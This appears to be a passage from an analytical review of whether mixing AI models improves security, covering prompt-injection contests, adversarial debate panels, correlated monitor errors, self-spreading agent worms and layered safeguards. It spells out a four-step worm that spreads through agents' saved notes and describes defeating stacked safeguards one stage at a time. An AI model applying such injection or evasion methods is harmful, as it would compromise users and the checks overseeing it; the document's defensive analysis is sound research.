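Part of the work of adapting an attack to a new AI model may already be close to zero. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacker model trained to write prompt injections against one leading model. Without further training, the attacker also worked on models it had never practised against, including GPT-6 Luna. Its owner can pay for the training once and then try it on each new target for little more than the price of the queries. However, the attackers trained in *Heads of Security* almost always failed against several of their targets, so those models would take more work to attack.

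Public contests give another rough measure of the work involved. In the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 (about 200 attempts per success) and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12 per success). On each model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The prize fund was $40,000 for 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each, although many contestants presumably spent far more time than the prizes paid for. Contestants could also see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually cannot.

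These rates show how variety can lower security. If a company gave half its staff Opus and half Gemini, and attackers targeted staff at random, about 4.5% of attempts would succeed at the contest's rates. That is nine times the rate with Opus alone, although the mixture might keep some attacks from working on everyone.

Gray Swan repeated its contest several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The published 2025 results compare models one at a time, so they show which models are harder to attack but not how much longer an attacker would need to break a mixed fleet.

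### Groups of models that check each other

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a mixture. In each panel, three models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. Some panels had three copies of one model, while others had two copies and a different model. In the hostile panels, the researchers told one member to argue confidently for a wrong answer.

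In a group of three copies of Llama 3.1 70B working on hard mathematics problems, the honest members ended up right 42% of the time. Replacing one copy with an honest GPT-OSS-120B raised this to 71%, but replacing it with a hostile one lowered it to 22%. On these figures, the swap gains 29 points if the new model is honest and loses 20 if it is hostile, so it helps on average if the chance that the new model is hostile is below about 59%.

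Nilayam and colleagues get a much higher break-even point, about 98%, because they measure the share of changed answers that were harmful. That share was already 89% in the uniform panel, so it had little room to rise. Final accuracy is probably the better measure for someone who has to use the answer.

Variety also helped when one member of a panel was already hostile. The researchers took problems that every honest member first got right and counted how often at least one honest member later switched to a wrong answer. This happened on 14% of the problems in a panel of three honest Llamas and on 31% when one Llama was hostile. When the researchers kept the hostile Llama but replaced one of the honest ones with GPT-OSS-120B, the rate fell to 6%.

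Some of this benefit may come from GPT-OSS-120B being better at mathematics rather than from its being different. The 6% figure also includes GPT-OSS-120B's own answers. A fairer test would add a different model no more accurate than Llama. The hostile member also followed fixed instructions and did not search for an argument that would fool both kinds of model.

An attacker may instead place one bad input where every model will read it. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, asked eight AI services to find and repair errors in tasks. All eight failed on 4.6% of tasks when each service got an error drawn separately from the same pool, and on 7.0% when they all got the same error. The average failure rate hardly changed, from 59.2% to 59.9%. The result did not meet the study's own standard for confirmation, and nobody had designed the errors to deceive. A similar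 effect is still plausible in attacks, because a single deceptive document could fool every model that checks it.

More checkers cannot remove an error they share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a version of this for AI monitors built on one foundation model. A standard formula shows the idea. If each of N monitors has random error with a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between their errors, the variance of their average is:

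r + (1 − r)/N

With r at 0.2, ten monitors reduce the variance from 1 to 0.28, and a hundred reduce it to 0.208. Adding more monitors can't bring it below 0.2 unless they have different weaknesses, which would lower r.

### Prompts that spread between agents

Self-spreading prompts are the closest AI counterpart to an epidemic. Many AI agents keep files of notes and pending tasks and reread them on a schedule. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used this habit to build a worm out of ordinary text:

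1. An attacker posts a message where an agent will read it.
2. The agent copies the message, or a summary of it, into one of its files.
3. It later rereads the file and treats the text as an instruction.
4. It posts the text in a shared channel, where another agent picks it up.

No step requires a programming error or a person's help. In a controlled test, the worm made three jumps between agents built on different frameworks, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. Zha and Wang did not have to adapt it to each framework, and it worked with every model they tested. Differences between frameworks did not stop it, because all of them let agents write down what they read and act on it later.

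Rewording can slow such a worm. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a similar attack in which copies written by a model lost some of their meaning, which limited how far they spread. The rewording also made the copies harder to detect by exact text matching. But Zha and Wang used an automated search to find wording that survives summarization, so an attacker can recover some of the lost spread.

The epidemic arithmetic shows how much a mixture of models could help. Let R0 be the number of agents that each infected agent infects in a uniform fleet, and suppose the worm is only t times as likely to infect an agent that runs a different model from the one it was written for. In a fleet of k equally common models that send messages at random, the number becomes:

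R0 × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × t]

If R0 is 2 and t is 0.1, two models reduce it to 1.1 and three reduce it to 0.8, which stops the worm. If t is 0.5, two models give 1.5 and ten give 1.1, and no number of models brings it below 1. Variety therefore helps less when the worm also works well on other models. Zha and Wang's finding that the worm worked on every model suggests that t may be high, but measuring it would require releasing the same worm into uniform and mixed fleets and comparing how far it spreads.

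Rules about what agents may do with messages could work regardless of which models the agents run. Zha and Wang propose blocking an agent from rereading outside text it has saved, and removing its riskier powers after it has read something untrusted. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable result for false statements that spread by accident. The choice of models affected how far the statements spread, but most of the improvement came from adjusting how much agents trusted each other. With these rules, each false statement produced at most one other on average, even when 20% of the checks were wrong.

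### Mixing models or stacking checks

A company with two different checks against harmful messages can apply each check to a different half of its users (mixing) or run every message through both (the equivalent of pyramiding). In the phage experiments, pyramiding worked better because a phage gained nothing from escaping only one defence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the chance that one attack passes two checks. If the checks let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance is:

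p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to two checks that each miss 10% of attacks, when an attacker sends the same message to everyone:

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixing: average share of users reached** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Mixing: chance of reaching at least half** | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
| **Mixing: chance of reaching everyone** | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
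| **Stacking: chance of reaching everyone** | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

Stacking is never worse than mixing here, so the ranking from biology still holds when the checks share flaws. But stacking's advantage shrinks as the checks' failures overlap, and disappears when they fail on the same messages. Mixing also gives no extra protection against the worst outcome, because a message that passes both checks reaches everyone under either arrangement.

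An attacker who can work on the checks separately removes much of the remaining advantage. Suppose there are two checks, and each independently passes 1 message in 100. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about 10,000 attempts on average to pass both. One who can find a trick for each check in turn, and then combine the tricks in one message, needs about 200. A person, unlike a phage, can test against a private copy of one check before moving to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards by breaking one stage after another.

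Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether real safeguards fail independently. They protected two older open models with seven safeguards, including a filter for unusual text, a separate model that judges prompts and answers, and detectors that read the protected model's internal activity. For each safeguard, an automated attacker used details of how that safeguard worked to search for ways to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

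Some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence, so the experiment included a baseline. Two separate runs of the attack with no safeguard succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, well within the uncertainty. No pair was therefore clearly more alike or clearly more diverse than the baseline. The 0.62 does not belong in the formula above, because the attacker used different prompts against each safeguard.

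Most of the safeguards added little. Without protection, the attack succeeded against the main target 74% of the time. The judging model reduced this to 3%, and a method that compares the target's responses to slightly altered prompts reduced it to 65%. The other five made no clear difference. A second attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the judging model 19% of the time, so even the best safeguard was much weaker against an unfamiliar attacker.

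The full stack also let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted, wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. It wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests in a test designed to provoke such mistakes. A company could hardly accept that rate in a product, and the table doesn't show this drawback of stacking.

Many defences look strong until an attacker adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The 12 defences used a variety of techniques, but a product that relies on one of them isn't protected by the others.

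Adding a different kind of check protected secrets better than using a different supplier's model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret under their default settings, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easy to write when the secrets are known in advance, but one that recognises every unwise payment or misleading summary would be much harder to write.

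### Mixed suppliers and added complexity

*Scaling Sameness*, a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues for variety in AI systems where several agents work together. It warns that agents with the same blind spot can all agree on a wrong answer, so that none raises an alarm and the failure looks like success. It recommends varying the models and their training, adding human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning. The institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), accepts that using one model makes a system easier to maintain and predict.

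Ghanem adds that a system built from one family of models is predictable to attackers, and that a trick that works on one part is likely to work on related parts, which makes a single discovery worth more. This argument holds to the extent that the models share weaknesses. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. A rule that simply required two suppliers could therefore add cost without much protection.

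Systems of several agents give attackers extra routes. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways to attack such systems and tests them on one with six agents. A single unchecked result from a tool could compromise the whole chain. Four design changes cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. These routes exist mainly because agents trust one another, which they may do whether they run the same model or different ones, so the result is evidence against complex systems more than against variety.

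The software that connects models and agents is another weak point. Google's researchers counted over 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, and half were in frameworks for coordinating agents. A company that uses only one supplier may still need such a framework, but each model it adds means more connections, access keys and settings to protect.

The risk of adding a model depends on what the company lets it do. A model that can only block payments will at worst stop some legitimate ones, but a model that can make payments gives an attacker another way to steal money.
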